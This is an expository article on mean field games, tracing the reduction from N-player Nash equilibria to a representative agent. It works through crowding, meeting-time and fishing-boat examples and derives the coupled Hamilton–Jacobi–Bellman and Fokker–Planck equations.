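# Mean field games: from many players to one representative agent and two coupled equations

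## What problem does a mean field game solve?

A mean field game is a model of strategic choice in a very large population. The players are interchangeable and each is too small to affect the whole, yet each one's costs depend on what the whole population does. Owners of electric cars are a standard example. No single owner changes the price of electricity, but all of them plugging in at six in the evening does, so every owner would rather charge when the others are not charging. Vaccination decisions and the movement of pedestrian crowds have the same structure. The subject dates from about 2005 and combines game theory, probability and control theory, which is the mathematics of steering a system over time at the lowest cost. A game among N players who all move at once becomes impossible to solve long before N is large, but a problem about one typical player facing a whole population can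 often be solved.

### Players, states and costs

The idea of a solution comes from John Nash. Suppose player i pays a cost Jᵢ that depends on the strategies s₁, …, s_N of all N players. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own:

Jᵢ(s₁, …, sᵢ, …, s_N) ≤ Jᵢ(s₁, …, s′, …, s_N) for every player i and every alternative s′.

Players here minimise costs. Many texts have them maximise rewards instead, which only flips the inequality. The equilibrium condition rules out only the gains a player could make by acting alone. Drivers on a road network can be in equilibrium even when a planner could shorten the average journey by assigning routes. An equilibrium is therefore a prediction of what self-interested players do, and it may be a poor outcome for all of them. Some games have no equilibrium in which each player makes one definite choice.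 Cardaliaguet (2021), in *A short course on Mean field games*, recounts theorems of Nash (1950) and Glicksberg (1952) that guarantee an equilibrium if players may randomise, provided that costs vary continuously with the strategies and the strategy sets are compact (for sets of numbers, closed and bounded).

In a mean field game a strategy is a plan for moving through time. Each player has a *state*, a list of d numbers such as a position or a level of wealth, and steers it with a control αₜ from time 0 to a final time T, the horizon. Chance moves the state as well. The simplest law of motion is

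dXₜ = αₜ dt + √(2ν) dBₜ,

where Bₜ is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random jitter. Over a short interval of length h the state shifts by about αₜh, plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and variance 2νh in each coordinate. The number ν, the viscosity, sets the strength of the noise. Each player's noise is independent of everyone else's.

The player picks the control that minimises an expected total cost,

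E[ ∫₀ᵀ ( L(Xₜ, αₜ) + F(Xₜ, mₜ) ) dt + G(X_T, m_T) ],

in which mₜ stands for the distribution of the population at time t. Everything under the integral is *running cost*, which accumulates along the way. L is the price of effort, often |α|²/2, so that moving twice as fast costs four times as much per unit of time. F is the cost that the crowd imposes. G is the *terminal cost*, which falls due once, at T. For a pedestrian crossing a station hall, L is the strain of hurrying, F the discomfort of a packed spot, and G the penalty for being far from the platform when the train leaves.

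### The crowd as a distribution

With N players the distribution has a concrete meaning. Put weight 1/N on the state of each player, and the result is the *empirical measure*,

mᴺ = (1/N) Σⱼ δ(xⱼ),

where δ(x) is one unit of mass sitting at x. The mass that mᴺ puts on a region is the fraction of players who are there. The empirical measure carries no names: swap two players and it stays the same. A game in which each player's cost depends on the others only through this measure is *anonymous*. Player 1, as Lacker (2018), in *Mean field games and interacting particle systems*, explains, has no more interest in player 2 than in player 3. All of mean field theory in its basic form rests on this symmetry. (Some authors leave the player out of the average and put weight 1/(N − 1) on each of the others. The difference shrinks like 1/N.)

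Comparing crowds requires a distance between distributions. The usual one is d₁, called the Monge–Kantorovich or Wasserstein distance. If the two distributions are piles of sand, d₁ is the smallest average distance the grains must travel to turn one pile into the other. Formally, it is the smallest possible value of E|X − Y| when X follows one distribution and Y the other.

If one player among N jumps a distance C while the rest stay put, the empirical measure mᴺ moves by at most C/N in the distance d₁. This bound makes precise the claim that a single player is negligible. A small fraction of players can still matter if they are far away. In Cardaliaguet's example, a fraction 1/n of a crowd stands at distance n from zero and everyone else stands at zero. However large n becomes, this crowd remains at distance 1 from a crowd standing entirely at zero. But if N states are drawn independently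 from a distribution m with finite average distance from the origin, d₁(mᴺ, m) goes to zero with probability one as N grows. This version of the law of large numbers justifies replacing N scattered points with a smooth density.

### Why nobody solves the exact game

The natural unknown for player i is a value function, which gives the lowest expected cost the player can achieve from a given moment on. Since that cost depends on where all the players are, the function takes all N states as arguments, which makes Nd variables besides time. Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues (2015), in *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games*, describe the exact equilibrium by N such functions that solve N partial differential equations. The equations have to be solved together, because player i's equation contains the movements of all the other players, which depend on their value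 functions.

If each player moves in a plane (d = 2) and the functions are stored on a grid with 100 points along each axis, one player has 10⁴ possible positions. Two players have 10⁸ joint positions, three have 10¹², and ten have 10⁴⁰. At eight bytes per number, storing one player's value function at one instant takes 8 terabytes with three players. The representative-agent problem needs only two functions, a value and a density, on the original 10⁴ points at each time. The number of joint configurations also grows exponentially with the number of players in discrete time. Huang (2018), in *Mean Field Games*, counts 4⁵⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, configurations for 50 players who each have two states and two actions.

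Symmetry reduces the number of situations a player has to consider. In an anonymous game, player i needs to know only their own state and how many others occupy each state. With 50 players and two states, that leaves 100 situations, because player i can be in either state and the number of the other 49 players in the first state can take 50 values. The reduction is not enough when there are many states. For the ten players in the plane, not distinguishing between the other nine divides the 10⁴⁰ points by about 9! = 362,880, which still leaves about 2.8 × 10³⁴.

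An exact equilibrium strategy also requires each player to observe every other player all the time, because player i's control is a function of all N states. Drivers don't do this, so a theory that required it would be an unrealistic description of traffic even if a computer could calculate the strategies.

### From nonatomic games to mean field games

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern saw that games might not keep getting harder to analyze as the number of players grows. In a comparison Huang quotes, they say that an almost exact theory of a gas with about 10²⁵ particles is far easier than one of the solar system, with its nine major bodies, because the laws of statistics apply to the gas.

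Economists followed this up first for games without time. Robert Aumann's 1964 paper on markets treated the traders as a continuum, like the points of a line segment. Games with a continuum of players are called *nonatomic* because no player is an atom, meaning a single point with positive measure. David Schmeidler, and then Andreu Mas-Colell, defined non-cooperative equilibrium for such populations and proved that equilibria exist. Schmeidler's examples were elections and drivers choosing among several roads. In 1988, Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal studied "anonymous sequential games", which have infinitely many players and unfold over time, but Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006) still noted in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games* that most work on large populations used static models.

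By then two groups had independently reached a theory for players who move continuously under noise. In Paris, the mathematicians Lasry and Lions (2006), in *Jeux à champ moyen. I*, started from the Nash equilibria of N players in long-run problems and derived limiting equations as N goes to infinity. Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines in Montreal, with Minyi Huang, came from control engineering and worked in the opposite direction. They postulated a distribution for the crowd, computed one agent's best control against it, and required that agents who all use this control reproduce the distribution. They applied the method to linear dynamics with quadratic costs from 2003 and extended it to nonlinear models in 2006. They called the requirement the "Nash certainty equivalence principle", but the field did not take that name. The method appealed to engineers partly because each agent needed only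 to observe its own state and know some statistics of the population.

The name that stuck came from the Paris group, and Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, explain it as an analogy with statistical mechanics. Physicists studying many identical particles replace the separate pulls of all the others on a given particle with a single averaged influence, the mean field. Lacker gives a simple example in which N particles on a line each drift toward their average position, at a speed proportional to their distance from it, while independent noise shakes each one. The drifts average to zero, so the mean position moves only by the average of the N noises, which shrinks to zero as N grows. In the limit, the mean stays where it began, each particle drifts toward that fixed position, and the particles no longer influence one another.

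Unlike a particle, which responds by a fixed law to the crowd as it is now, a player who plans ahead has to respond to where the crowd will be later, and that depends on what everyone else is planning. For example, a pedestrian might turn away from an exit that is still clear because they expect a queue to form there within a minute.

### A population that is its own best response

A game without time or noise shows what an equilibrium is when the players are too many to list. Let each player pick a position x on a line and pay

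x²/2 + log m(x),

where m is the density of the population. The x²/2 draws everyone toward the origin, and log m(x) rises with the density, so it pushes them apart. The logarithm is negative where the density is below one, but only differences in cost between positions matter.

No single player alters m, so each takes it as given and looks for the cheapest position. In equilibrium every occupied position must cost the same amount, λ say, and no empty position may cost less; otherwise someone would move. In this game no position can be empty, because log m goes to minus infinity as m goes to zero and a vacant spot would be infinitely attractive. Hence, for every x,

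x²/2 + log m(x) = λ, which gives m(x) = e^λ · e^(−x²/2).

Since the total mass must be one, e^λ = 1/√(2π). The density is therefore the standard normal, and every player has the same cost, λ = −½ log(2π) ≈ −0.919. At the origin, the density is 0.399, its logarithm is −0.919, and the distance term is 0. At x = 2, the density is 0.054, its logarithm is −2.919, and the distance term is 2, so the sum is again −0.919.

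Other bell curves fail the test. If the population is normal with mean zero and variance s², the cost at x is (x²/2)(1 − 1/s²) plus a constant, which is the same for every x only when s = 1. With s = 2 the cost is 3x²/8 plus a constant, so it is lowest at the origin and every player wants to move there. With s = ½ it is −3x²/2 plus a constant, so every player wants to move ever farther from the origin.

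A population is its own best response if, when every player minimises their cost given that population, the same population is a possible result. Other results may also be possible. Against a standard normal crowd, all positions cost the same, so any distribution of players is a best response to that crowd. However, the standard normal is the only distribution that is a best response to itself. The equilibrium condition therefore determines the distribution of players but not the position of any particular player.

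Cardaliaguet obtains the normal density by formally substituting into a more general formula, whose assumptions include a crowding cost that is zero at zero density. The logarithm violates these assumptions, but the direct calculation above does not depend on them. If the crowding cost is m(x) instead of log m(x), it is zero at zero density, and the equilibrium density becomes λ − x²/2 where that is positive and zero elsewhere. Setting the total mass to one gives λ ≈ 0.655, so the population lies between about −1.14 and 1.14. Everyone in that interval has a total cost of 0.655, and every position outside it has a higher cost.

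Both versions use the density at the player's own position, but N separate points have no density, so a game with finitely many players would have to use something like a count of neighbours within a small radius. When the model includes time, the same equilibrium condition applies to a path of distributions from time 0 to T. Each player chooses the best control given the path, and all the players' controls together must generate that path. The best control is computed backward from T, while the distribution evolves forward from time 0, which gives the theory's two coupled equations.

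## How do many players become one agent facing a distribution?

Give each of N players the law of motion from the previous section, with a control and a noise of their own:

dXⁱₜ = αⁱₜ dt + √(2ν) dBⁱₜ for i = 1, …, N.

The starting positions are independent draws from a distribution m₀, and the Brownian motions are independent of the starting positions and of one another. Player i minimises

Jᵢ = E[ ∫₀ᵀ ( L(Xⁱₜ, αⁱₜ) + F(Xⁱₜ, mᴺₜ) ) dt + G(Xⁱ_T, mᴺ_T) ],

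where mᴺₜ is the empirical measure of all N positions at time t. L, F and G have no index i because all the players share them, and the other players enter only through mᴺ. That still leaves a lot of room. The cost can depend on the average position, on the spread, or on the share of players within ten metres, so a mean field interaction is more general than an interaction through the mean, as Laurière notes in *Introduction to Mean Field Games* (2022). In the version that Carmona, Delarue and Lachapelle (2012) study in *Control of McKean-Vlasov Dynamics versus Mean Field Games*, the crowd also affects the motion: the drift is a function b(t, x, m, α), so a dense crowd can slow a pedestrian down as well as annoy them.

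In principle, a player's strategy can depend on everyone's current and past positions. But players who watch and remember can punish one another, which makes far too many outcomes possible. Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2018), in *On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria*, recall the "folk theorem" for such games, which says that any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what they could secure alone. Punishment makes little sense among a million indistinguishable players, who can't all observe each other. The theory therefore starts with strategies of the form αⁱₜ = φ(t, Xⁱₜ), which depend only on time and the player's own state, and looks for an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same function φ. Players may be in different states, but any two in the same state at the same time do the same thing.

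### What one player can change

Suppose everyone uses φ and player 1 considers switching to φ′. The switch changes player 1's path, which affects how much effort they use and where they go. These effects do not shrink as N grows. The switch also changes the crowd, but if it moves player 1 by a distance C, the crowd changes by at most C/N in the distance d₁. If F changes by at most K per unit of d₁, this changes player 1's running cost by at most KC/N.

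In the basic model, the other players do not react to player 1, because their controls depend only on their own states. If the drift depends on the crowd, each of their states shifts by an amount of order 1/N, and together these shifts move the empirical measure by another amount of order 1/N. So for large N, player 1 can take the crowd as given, much as a shopper takes the price of bread.

### Why the crowd becomes predictable

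The empirical measure is still random, because N separate noises drive it. If all players use φ(t, Xⁱₜ) and the drift does not depend on the crowd, their states are exactly independent. Then mᴺₜ converges to a deterministic distribution mₜ as N grows, by the law of large numbers.

A crowd that affects the motion makes this harder. Each player's path now depends on everyone else's, and the law of large numbers for independent draws no longer applies directly. What rescues the argument is *propagation of chaos*, a theory that goes back to the mathematician Mark Kac. "Chaos" here means independence. The players start out independent, their interaction makes them dependent, and the theorem states that the dependence vanishes as N grows: for any fixed number k of players, the joint distribution of their k paths converges to that of k independent paths. Each path follows the *McKean–Vlasov equation*,

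dXₜ = b(t, Xₜ, 𝓛(Xₜ), φ(t, Xₜ)) dt + √(2ν) dBₜ,

where 𝓛(Xₜ) is the probability distribution, or law, of Xₜ. The odd feature of this equation is that the drift depends on the distribution of the equation's own solution.

The previous section's particles, which drift toward their average, show how fast the dependence fades as their number grows. Here they all start at one point, drift at a speed equal to their distance from the average, and receive noise with ν = ½. After one unit of time, the correlation between two particles is 0.40 if there are two particles in total, 0.12 if there are ten, and 0.013 if there are a hundred.

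Cardaliaguet proves the general result by giving each player a shadow. The shadow starts at the same point as the player and receives the same noise, but its drift uses the theoretical distribution m(t) where the player's drift uses the empirical measure. Shadows do not interact, so they are independent, and each has distribution m(t). When one subtracts the shadow's path from the player's, the noise cancels, and the gap between them can grow for only two reasons. Existing gaps feed back through the drift, and the empirical measure of the shadows differs a little from m(t). Assume that the drift is Lipschitz, which means that it changes at most in proportion to changes in the position and the crowd. Gronwall's inequality, a standard bound on quantities that feed their own growth, then gives

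maxₜ |Xⁱₜ − X̄ⁱₜ| ≤ C ∫₀ᵀ d₁(m̄ᴺₛ, m(s)) ds.

X̄ⁱ is the shadow of player i, and m̄ᴺ is the empirical measure of the shadows. The constant C depends on the horizon and the drift but not on N. Since the shadows are independent, the right-hand side goes to zero on average as N grows. The constant from Gronwall's inequality grows exponentially with T, so the bound is weaker over long horizons.

### The loop that defines an equilibrium

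Because the crowd is predictable and no single player can influence it, the game reduces to a problem for one representative agent. Given a path of distributions (mₜ), this agent minimises the same expected cost as player i, with mₜ in place of mᴺₜ. This is an ordinary control problem. The crowd can still move, but it enters the costs only as a known function of time.

It remains to find the right path, and four steps define it:

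1. Guess a path of distributions (mₜ) that starts at m₀.
2. Find the strategy φ that minimises the representative agent's cost against this path.
3. Compute the distribution of the agent's state at each time when the agent uses φ.
4. Require this distribution to equal mₜ at every time.

A path that meets the requirement is a mean field equilibrium. In step 3, one agent can represent the whole population because the players all use φ and their noises are independent. If the agent has a 20% chance of being in the station hall at noon, then 20% of the population is there at noon. If several strategies tie for best in step 2, players may split among them, and the guess only has to match the distribution from one such split.

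Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, call the condition in step 2 *optimality* and the one in step 4 *consistency*.

One of the first examples in the field asks when a meeting will start if the organisers announce a time but wait until enough people have arrived. Suppose each person aims to arrive τ minutes after the announced time, and actually arrives at τ plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The meeting starts S minutes after the announced time, when 84% of the people are there. Each person wants to arrive close to both the announced time and the real start, so they minimise the expected sum of half the squared distance to each. The best target is then halfway between the two, at τ = S/2.

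If people expect the meeting to start on time (S = 0), they aim for minute 0. Since 84% of a normal distribution lies below one standard deviation above its mean, the quota is complete at minute 5, so their expectation was wrong. If they expect a start at minute 20, they aim for minute 10 and the quota is complete at minute 15, so they are wrong again. In general, if people expect a start at minute S, the meeting starts at minute S/2 + 5. The expected and actual times match only when S = 10, in which case people aim for minute 5 and the meeting starts ten minutes late, as they expected.

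Repeating the loop works in this example, where the guesses go from 0 to 5, 7.5, 8.75 and on toward 10. But an equilibrium is defined only as a path that reproduces itself, and repeated guessing may not lead to one. Whether it does depends on how strongly people respond to the crowd.

### What the reduction assumes

The argument used four assumptions, each at a different point.

- *Interchangeable players.* Because everyone has the same L, F and G, and nobody cares who is who, one strategy φ can serve for all. Laurière splits this into homogeneity (same costs and dynamics) and anonymity.
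- *Negligible individuals.* Nobody can move the crowd alone. A bank large enough to move the market on its own violates this even if there are a thousand small banks around it.
- *Independent noise.* The errors average out only if they are separate. If a train strike delays everybody at once, mₜ remains random however many players there are.
- *Correct foresight.* Players know the whole path (mₜ) in advance, and in equilibrium they are right about it. The theory does not explain how they learn it.

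Researchers have relaxed all of these assumptions to some degree, and a later section covers what happens when they fail. Homogeneity and anonymity have received much of the attention. According to *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games beyond Perfect Homogeneity* (2025), models can give up perfect homogeneity and anonymity and still keep many of the theory's advantages.

### Two meanings of "representative agent"

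Macroeconomists usually mean something else by a representative agent. In their simplest models, one household with average income and wealth stands in for the whole economy, so there is no distribution. In a mean field game, the players solve the same problem but occupy different states, and the model tracks how they are distributed across those states.

Averaging the population loses information that determines when the meeting starts. If we replace every player with the average one, whose arrival error is zero, everyone arrives exactly at τ and the meeting starts at S = τ. Since τ = S/2, the only solution is S = 0, which means the meeting starts on time. With the actual population, it starts ten minutes late because the start depends on the slowest sixth of the arrivals, and the average contains no information about them.

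Economists have long had models that track the distribution of agents. Cardaliaguet (2015), in *PDE Aspects of Mean Field Games*, lists the heterogeneous-agent models of Bewley, Aiyagari, and Krusell and Smith, published between 1986 and 1998, as similar to mean field games. In Aiyagari's model, households have different amounts of savings and interact only through the wage and the interest rate. They are price takers, meaning that each decides how much to consume as if its choice affected neither. One solves the model with a loop like the one above, by guessing the interest rate, solving the household's saving problem, adding up the resulting savings of all households, and checking whether the total is consistent with the guessed rate.

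### When a planner chooses for everyone

In mean field control, the players cooperate, and a planner picks one strategy for all of them to minimise the average cost. The players, costs and noise are the same as in the game, so the two problems are easy to confuse.

A function with two slots separates them. Write J(φ′; φ) for the expected cost of a player who uses φ′ while everyone else uses φ. A strategy φ̂ is an equilibrium if

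J(φ̂; φ̂) ≤ J(φ′; φ̂) for every φ′.

The comparison changes only the first argument of J, because a single deviator does not change the crowd. The planner instead minimises J(φ; φ), where changing φ changes both arguments because the whole crowd changes strategy together.

The game and the control problem therefore differ in the order of two operations. In the game, one fixes the crowd, optimises, and then matches the crowd to the result. In the control problem, one first matches the crowd to each candidate strategy by solving its McKean–Vlasov equation, and then optimises over the candidates. Carmona and colleagues draw this as a square with two routes from the N-player system to a limit problem. Along one route the players optimise before N goes to infinity, and along the other N goes to infinity first. The two routes lead to different problems, which generally have different solutions.

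The planner can never do worse than the equilibrium, because φ̂ is one of the strategies the planner could pick. How much better the planner does is easy to compute in a game without time or noise. Let each player choose a number a and pay

a²/2 + c·a·ā − a,

where ā is the average choice of the population and c ≥ 0 measures how much players get in each other's way. One can think of fishing boats. Spending a hours at sea costs a²/2 in effort, and each hour brings in a catch worth 1 − c·ā, which is lower the more the other boats fish.

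A single boat takes ā as given. Its cost is lowest where the derivative a + c·ā − 1 is zero, so its best response is a = 1 − c·ā. In equilibrium a = ā, which gives a = 1/(1 + c). With c = 1, every boat fishes for ½ and pays

1/8 + 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/8,

a profit of 1/8. The planner moves a and ā together and so minimises a²/2 + c·a² − a. The minimum is at a = 1/(1 + 2c), which is 1/3 when c = 1, and the cost is

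1/18 + 1/9 − 1/3 = −1/6.

Everyone would be better off fishing less. But 1/3 is not an equilibrium. Against ā = 1/3, a single boat does best with a = 2/3, for a cost of −2/9, which beats −1/6. If all the boats reason this way and fish for 2/3, each ends up with a cost of exactly zero. (The best response to 2/3 is 1/3 again, so boats that keep responding to last season's average swing back and forth forever.)

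The gap between −1/8 and −1/6 arises because no boat takes into account the total loss it causes the others. Suppose one of N boats fishes for a small extra amount δ. The average rises by δ/N, and every other boat, fishing for an amount a, loses c·a·δ/N. Each boat's loss goes to zero as N grows, and the reduction to one agent relies on this. But N − 1 boats bear the loss, so the total approaches c·a·δ.

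The planner counts the cost that each boat's fishing imposes on the others, so its marginal cost is a + 2c·ā − 1, while a single boat's is a + c·ā − 1. A tax can make up the difference. With c = 1, a tax of c·ā = 1/3 per unit fished changes each boat's best response to a = 1 − ā − 1/3, and the equilibrium becomes 1/3. If the revenue is returned in equal shares, every boat ends up with the planner's cost of −1/6.

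For any c the gap is c²/(2(1 + 2c)(1 + c)²), which is 1/24 when c = 1. *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games* (Carmona, Graves and Tan, 2018) instead measures inefficiency by dividing the cost of the worst equilibrium by the planner's cost. This ratio is a natural measure when all costs are positive, but it misleads here because the costs are negative. When c = 1, the equilibrium cost is −1/8 and the planner's cost is −1/6, so the ratio is 3/4, as if the equilibrium cost less than the optimum. Adding 1 to everyone's cost changes nobody's behaviour and leaves the gap at 1/24, but it changes the ratio to 1.05.

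### When is the equilibrium efficient?

Cardaliaguet and Rainer also use the difference, for games that unfold over time. They compare the equations for the equilibrium with those for the planner's optimum and find them nearly identical. When F is separate from the cost of effort, the planner's version has one more running cost,

∫ (δF/δm)(y, m, x) m(y) dy,

where (δF/δm)(y, m, x) is the rate at which the cost of a player at y changes when a little more of the population moves to x. The integral adds this up over everybody, so it is the harm that a player at x does to all the others. In the fishing game the corresponding term is c·ā. For smooth costs, with no terminal cost and a space without edges, they prove that every starting distribution has an efficient equilibrium exactly when this harm, measured relative to its average over the population, is zero everywhere.

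Few models meet that condition. For example, smog may depend on where everyone drives while all residents breathe it equally. F is then the same at every position, so no driver can lower their own exposure by moving. In equilibrium everyone drives as if there were no smog, whereas a planner would reroute them. The equilibrium here is efficient from every starting distribution only if F is constant, meaning that driving doesn't affect the smog.

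The two crowding games at the end of the previous section show that a small change in the cost can determine whether the equilibrium is also the optimum. With the cost x²/2 + log m(x), one more player at x raises the cost of each player there by 1/m(x), and there are m(x) of them, so the total harm is 1 wherever the player stands. The planner therefore has no reason to move anyone, so the normal distribution is both the equilibrium and the optimum. With the cost x²/2 + m(x), the harm is m(x), which is largest in the middle. The planner then spreads the population out from the interval between −1.14 and 1.14 to the one between −1.44 and 1.44, and the average cost falls from 0.655 to 0.624.

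## Where do the two coupled equations come from, and how is a simple case solved?

The loop that defines a mean field equilibrium has two steps. The first finds the best strategy against a given path of distributions, and the second finds the distribution that results when everyone uses that strategy. When time and positions are continuous, each step becomes a partial differential equation. We derive both equations for the law of motion dXₜ = αₜ dt + √(2ν) dBₜ and the effort cost L = |α|²/2, assuming at first that the players already know the path (mₜ).

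### One short step gives the HJB equation

The value function u(t, x) is the lowest expected cost from time t onward for a player who is at x at that time:

u(t, x) = min E[ ∫ₜᵀ ( |αₛ|²/2 + F(Xₛ, mₛ) ) ds + G(X_T, m_T) ], with Xₜ = x.

Computing u from this definition would mean comparing every possible plan for the rest of the game. The principle of dynamic programming, due to Richard Bellman, needs a comparison over a short time h only:

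u(t, x) = min E[ ∫ₜᵗ⁺ʰ ( |αₛ|²/2 + F(Xₛ, mₛ) ) ds + u(t + h, Xₜ₊ₕ) ].

The player incurs a cost over the next time interval of length h, then plays optimally from the state they have reached. Cardaliaguet and Porretta explain in *An introduction to Mean Field Game theory* that an optimal player therefore needs to know only the current state, not how they reached it.

Now let h be small and hold the control at a constant value a. The player moves from x to x + ah + √(2ν)ΔB, where each coordinate of ΔB has mean zero and variance h. Expanding u to second order and averaging over the noise gives

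E[u(t + h, Xₜ₊ₕ)] ≈ u + h( ∂ₜu + a·Du + νΔu ).

Here Du is the gradient of u in x, and Δu is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives in each coordinate. The second-order term stays because a Brownian increment over a step h has a typical size of √h, so its square has size h, like the other terms. In ordinary calculus, second-order terms have size h² and drop out. With ν = ½ and h = 0.01, a player with a = 1 drifts by 0.01, while the noise typically moves them by 0.1, whose square is also 0.01. Itô's formula is the general form of this expansion.

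Put the expansion into the dynamic programming principle, cancel u, divide by h and let h go to zero:

0 = ∂ₜu + νΔu + F(x, mₜ) + minₐ ( |a|²/2 + a·Du ).

The expression in brackets is smallest where its derivative a + Du is zero. So the best control is a = −Du, and the minimum is −|Du|²/2. This gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation,

−∂ₜu − νΔu + |Du|²/2 = F(x, mₜ), with u(T, x) = G(x, m_T).

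The player moves in the direction in which the value function falls fastest, at a speed equal to the slope. If the remaining cost falls by 2 for each metre toward the exit, the best speed is 2 metres per unit of time. At that speed, each unit of time takes 2 in effort and reduces the remaining cost by 4, for a net gain of 2. At a speed of 3, the effort would be 4.5 and the reduction 6, for a net gain of 1.5.

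The equation can be rearranged as −∂ₜu = F + νΔu − |Du|²/2, which gives the rate at which the remaining cost u at a fixed position falls over time. F is the current discomfort of a player at that position. The term νΔu is the effect of noise, which adds to the remaining cost at a local minimum of u, where any random displacement raises it, and reduces it at a local maximum. The last term subtracts the net gain from moving, since moving at speed |Du| lowers the remaining cost at the rate |Du|² but requires effort that adds half of that back.

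### Other costs and the general Hamiltonian

Other effort costs and laws of motion change only the minimisation. If the drift is b(x, a, m) and the running cost is L(x, a, m), which may now include F, define the *Hamiltonian*

H(x, p, m) = maxₐ [ −p·b(x, a, m) − L(x, a, m) ].

The HJB equation becomes −∂ₜu − νΔu + H(x, Du, m) = 0. Many texts keep F separate on the right-hand side, as above, and H then contains only the cost of effort. The minus signs turn the player's minimum into a maximum, so H is convex in p.

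For |a|²/2 this gives H = |p|²/2. If the players also cannot move faster than speed 1, then H = |p|²/2 where |p| ≤ 1 and H = |p| − ½ where |p| > 1, because players move at full speed there. If instead moving is harder in a dense crowd, and the effort is (1 + m)|a|²/2, then H = |p|²/(2(1 + m)). The best control is −Du/(1 + m), so players facing the same slope move half as fast at density 1 as in an empty place.

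In all these cases, the optimal drift is −D_pH, the negative of the derivative of H in its second argument. This follows from the envelope theorem: a small change in p also changes the best action a, but this has no first-order effect on H because a already maximizes the expression that defines H. The derivative of H in p is therefore the derivative of −p·b at a fixed action, which is −b. If the players can also control the strength of their noise, H depends on the second derivatives of u as well, and Cardaliaguet derives the equation for this more general case.

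### Checking that −Du is optimal

The derivation assumed that u exists and is smooth enough to expand. A *verification argument* runs the other way. Start with a smooth function u that solves the HJB equation, and let a player use any control α at all. Itô's formula gives

E[G(X_T, m_T)] = u(t, x) + E ∫ₜᵀ ( ∂ₛu + αₛ·Du + νΔu ) ds.

By the HJB equation, ∂ₛu + νΔu equals |Du|²/2 − F. Substitute this and move F and the effort cost to the left:

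(expected cost of α) = u(t, x) + ½ E ∫ₜᵀ |αₛ + Du(s, Xₛ)|² ds.

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if the player follows αₛ = −Du(s, Xₛ). So u is the lowest possible cost and −Du is the control that achieves it. By the same formula, a player who always moves 0.1 faster than this control for one unit of time adds 0.005 to their cost.

The value function is not always smooth, however. Without noise, a pedestrian halfway between two equally good exits can go either way, so u has a kink there and no gradient. Cardaliaguet notes that u is smooth only under strong assumptions, and that dynamic programming is, surprisingly, the hardest step to prove. Under weaker conditions u is still continuous and solves the HJB equation in a generalised sense, as a "viscosity solution" (the name is related to the number ν only historically). If the noise acts in every direction and the Hamiltonian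 is smooth, u is smooth and the verification argument applies unchanged.

### How the crowd moves

All players use the same feedback −Du and have independent noises, so the distribution of the population is the law of one player's state. To see how it changes, choose a smooth function φ of position and follow its average over the crowd. Itô's formula gives

d/dt ∫ φ m dx = ∫ ( −Du·Dφ + νΔφ ) m dx.

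If φ is close to 1 inside a station hall and close to 0 outside, the left-hand side is the rate at which the share of people in the hall changes. This form makes sense even when the crowd's distribution has no density, for instance when everyone starts from the same point.

To get an equation for m itself, move the derivatives from φ to m. This takes one integration by parts for the drift term and two for the noise term, and each integration changes the sign. If m vanishes far away, the right-hand side becomes ∫ φ ( div(m Du) + νΔm ) dx. Since φ was arbitrary, the two expressions that multiply it must be equal at every point:

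∂ₜm − νΔm − div(m Du) = 0, with m(0, x) = m₀(x).

This is the Fokker–Planck equation. The product of density and velocity, −m Du, is the flow of people through a point, and its divergence measures how much more flows out of a small region than flows in. The term νΔm, which also appears in the heat equation, fills dips in the density and flattens peaks. Taking φ = 1 everywhere shows that the total mass does not change, so nobody enters or leaves the game.

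### The full system

Writing both equations with the same m, as consistency requires, gives the MFG system:

−∂ₜu − νΔu + H(x, Du) = F(x, mₜ)

∂ₜm − νΔm − div( m D_pH(x, Du) ) = 0

m(0, x) = m₀(x), u(T, x) = G(x, m_T).

With the effort cost |α|²/2, H(x, Du) is |Du|²/2 and D_pH(x, Du) is Du.

The Fokker–Planck equation depends on the players' behaviour through Du, and the HJB equation depends on the crowd's distribution m through F and G. If F and G did not depend on m, one could solve the HJB equation once, take the gradient of u, and then solve the Fokker–Planck equation once. When they do depend on m, neither equation can be solved without the other. The terminal condition of the HJB equation is also unknown at the start, because G(x, m_T) depends on the crowd's final distribution.

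### Why one cannot start at time 0 and march forward

The MFG system has data at both ends of the time interval, whereas most equations of motion are initial-value problems, which start from the state at time 0 and compute each instant from the one before, as in a weather forecast. At time 0 we know where the players are, but not what their positions are worth to them, because that depends on the future. At time T we know the rule for the final cost, but not the final distribution of players.

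Information about the future therefore travels backward through u, while the population moves forward through m. Suppose a station will close one of its exits at time T. The closure changes the terminal cost, the HJB equation carries that change back to earlier times, and people near the exit start to walk away before it closes.

With noise in the model, the HJB equation is stable only when solved backward from T to 0, and the Fokker–Planck equation only when solved forward from 0 to T. Guessing u at time 0, solving both equations forward, and correcting the guess until u matches G at time T therefore fails. Forward in time, the HJB equation contains ∂ₜu = −νΔu, the heat equation with the wrong sign, which amplifies small ripples instead of smoothing them. With ν = 0.1, a ripple of wavelength 0.1 grows about fifty-fold in 0.01 units of time, and shorter ones grow much faster, so rounding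 errors soon swamp the solution.

The two equations are nevertheless closely related. Change u by a small amount w and keep only the terms proportional to w. The left-hand side of the HJB equation changes by −∂ₜw − νΔw + Du·Dw. Two integrations by parts then give, for any w and any density m that vanishes far away,

∫ m ( −νΔw + Du·Dw ) dx = ∫ w ( −νΔm − div(m Du) ) dx.

The operator on the right, which appears in the Fokker–Planck equation, is the *adjoint* of the operator on the left. An adjoint is to an operator on functions what the transpose is to a matrix. The time derivative also changes sign, from −∂ₜ to ∂ₜ, so one equation runs backward in time and the other forward.

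The two operators are adjoint because they describe the same random motion. Let w(t, x) be the probability that a player at x at time t will be on the platform at time T. Then w solves the linearised equation −∂ₜw − νΔw + Du·Dw = 0. The average of w over the crowd at time t, ∫ w m dx, is the share of the crowd that will be on the platform at T. This share does not depend on t, so the integral must stay constant while w and m change, which is possible only if the operators are adjoint.

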